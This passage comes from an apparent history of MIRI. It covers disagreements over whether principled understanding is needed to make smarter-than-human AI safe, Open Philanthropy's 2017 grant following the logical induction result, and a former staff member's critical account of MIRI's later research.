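Both sides thought people were unlikely to understand the first smarter-than-human systems in a principled way. Soares traced their other disagreements to two questions. He thought such systems would be much harder to make safe without that understanding, and that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. The second belief has held up poorly, since deep learning now dominates the field and MIRI's own attempt to find a different foundation had largely failed by 2020. Whether safety is much harder without principled understanding is still an open question, because the success of deep learning doesn't show that people can make its most capable systems safe.

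A theory might also help even if nobody builds an AI from it. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* collects four arguments for MIRI's approach, based on an earlier list by Issa Rice. One of Rice's arguments was that clearer concepts would help developers predict and fix safety problems, even without exact equations. This argument is easier to defend than the hope of building an agent from a finished theory, but it gives less reason to look for people who are exceptionally good at proofs.

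Logical induction partly changed the funder's view. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine-learning researcher interested in safety had reviewed the result very favourably. Open Philanthropy's advisers' arguments mostly still left it sceptical, but it was now more confident that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. The theorem had shown that MIRI could do impressive mathematics, but that addressed only half of the funder's doubts.

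### Accounts by former staff

Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 on logical induction and machine learning. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she wrote that she had said little in public about those years, largely because she had been afraid to. One of MIRI's leaders replied that he thought she was reporting her experiences truthfully as she remembered them, and he praised her research there.

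In a later comment that appears to be hers, Taylor said that MIRI had produced far fewer good publications since 2017, and that she didn't believe its private research was as good as its earlier public work. She added that she might be overestimating the change because she had become disillusioned. She was a former insider who had called herself a dissident in 2017, so she was well informed but not neutral. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had assessed MIRI's papers from 2015 and 2016, but outsiders could not check Taylor's judgement in the same way because MIRI kept most of its later results private.
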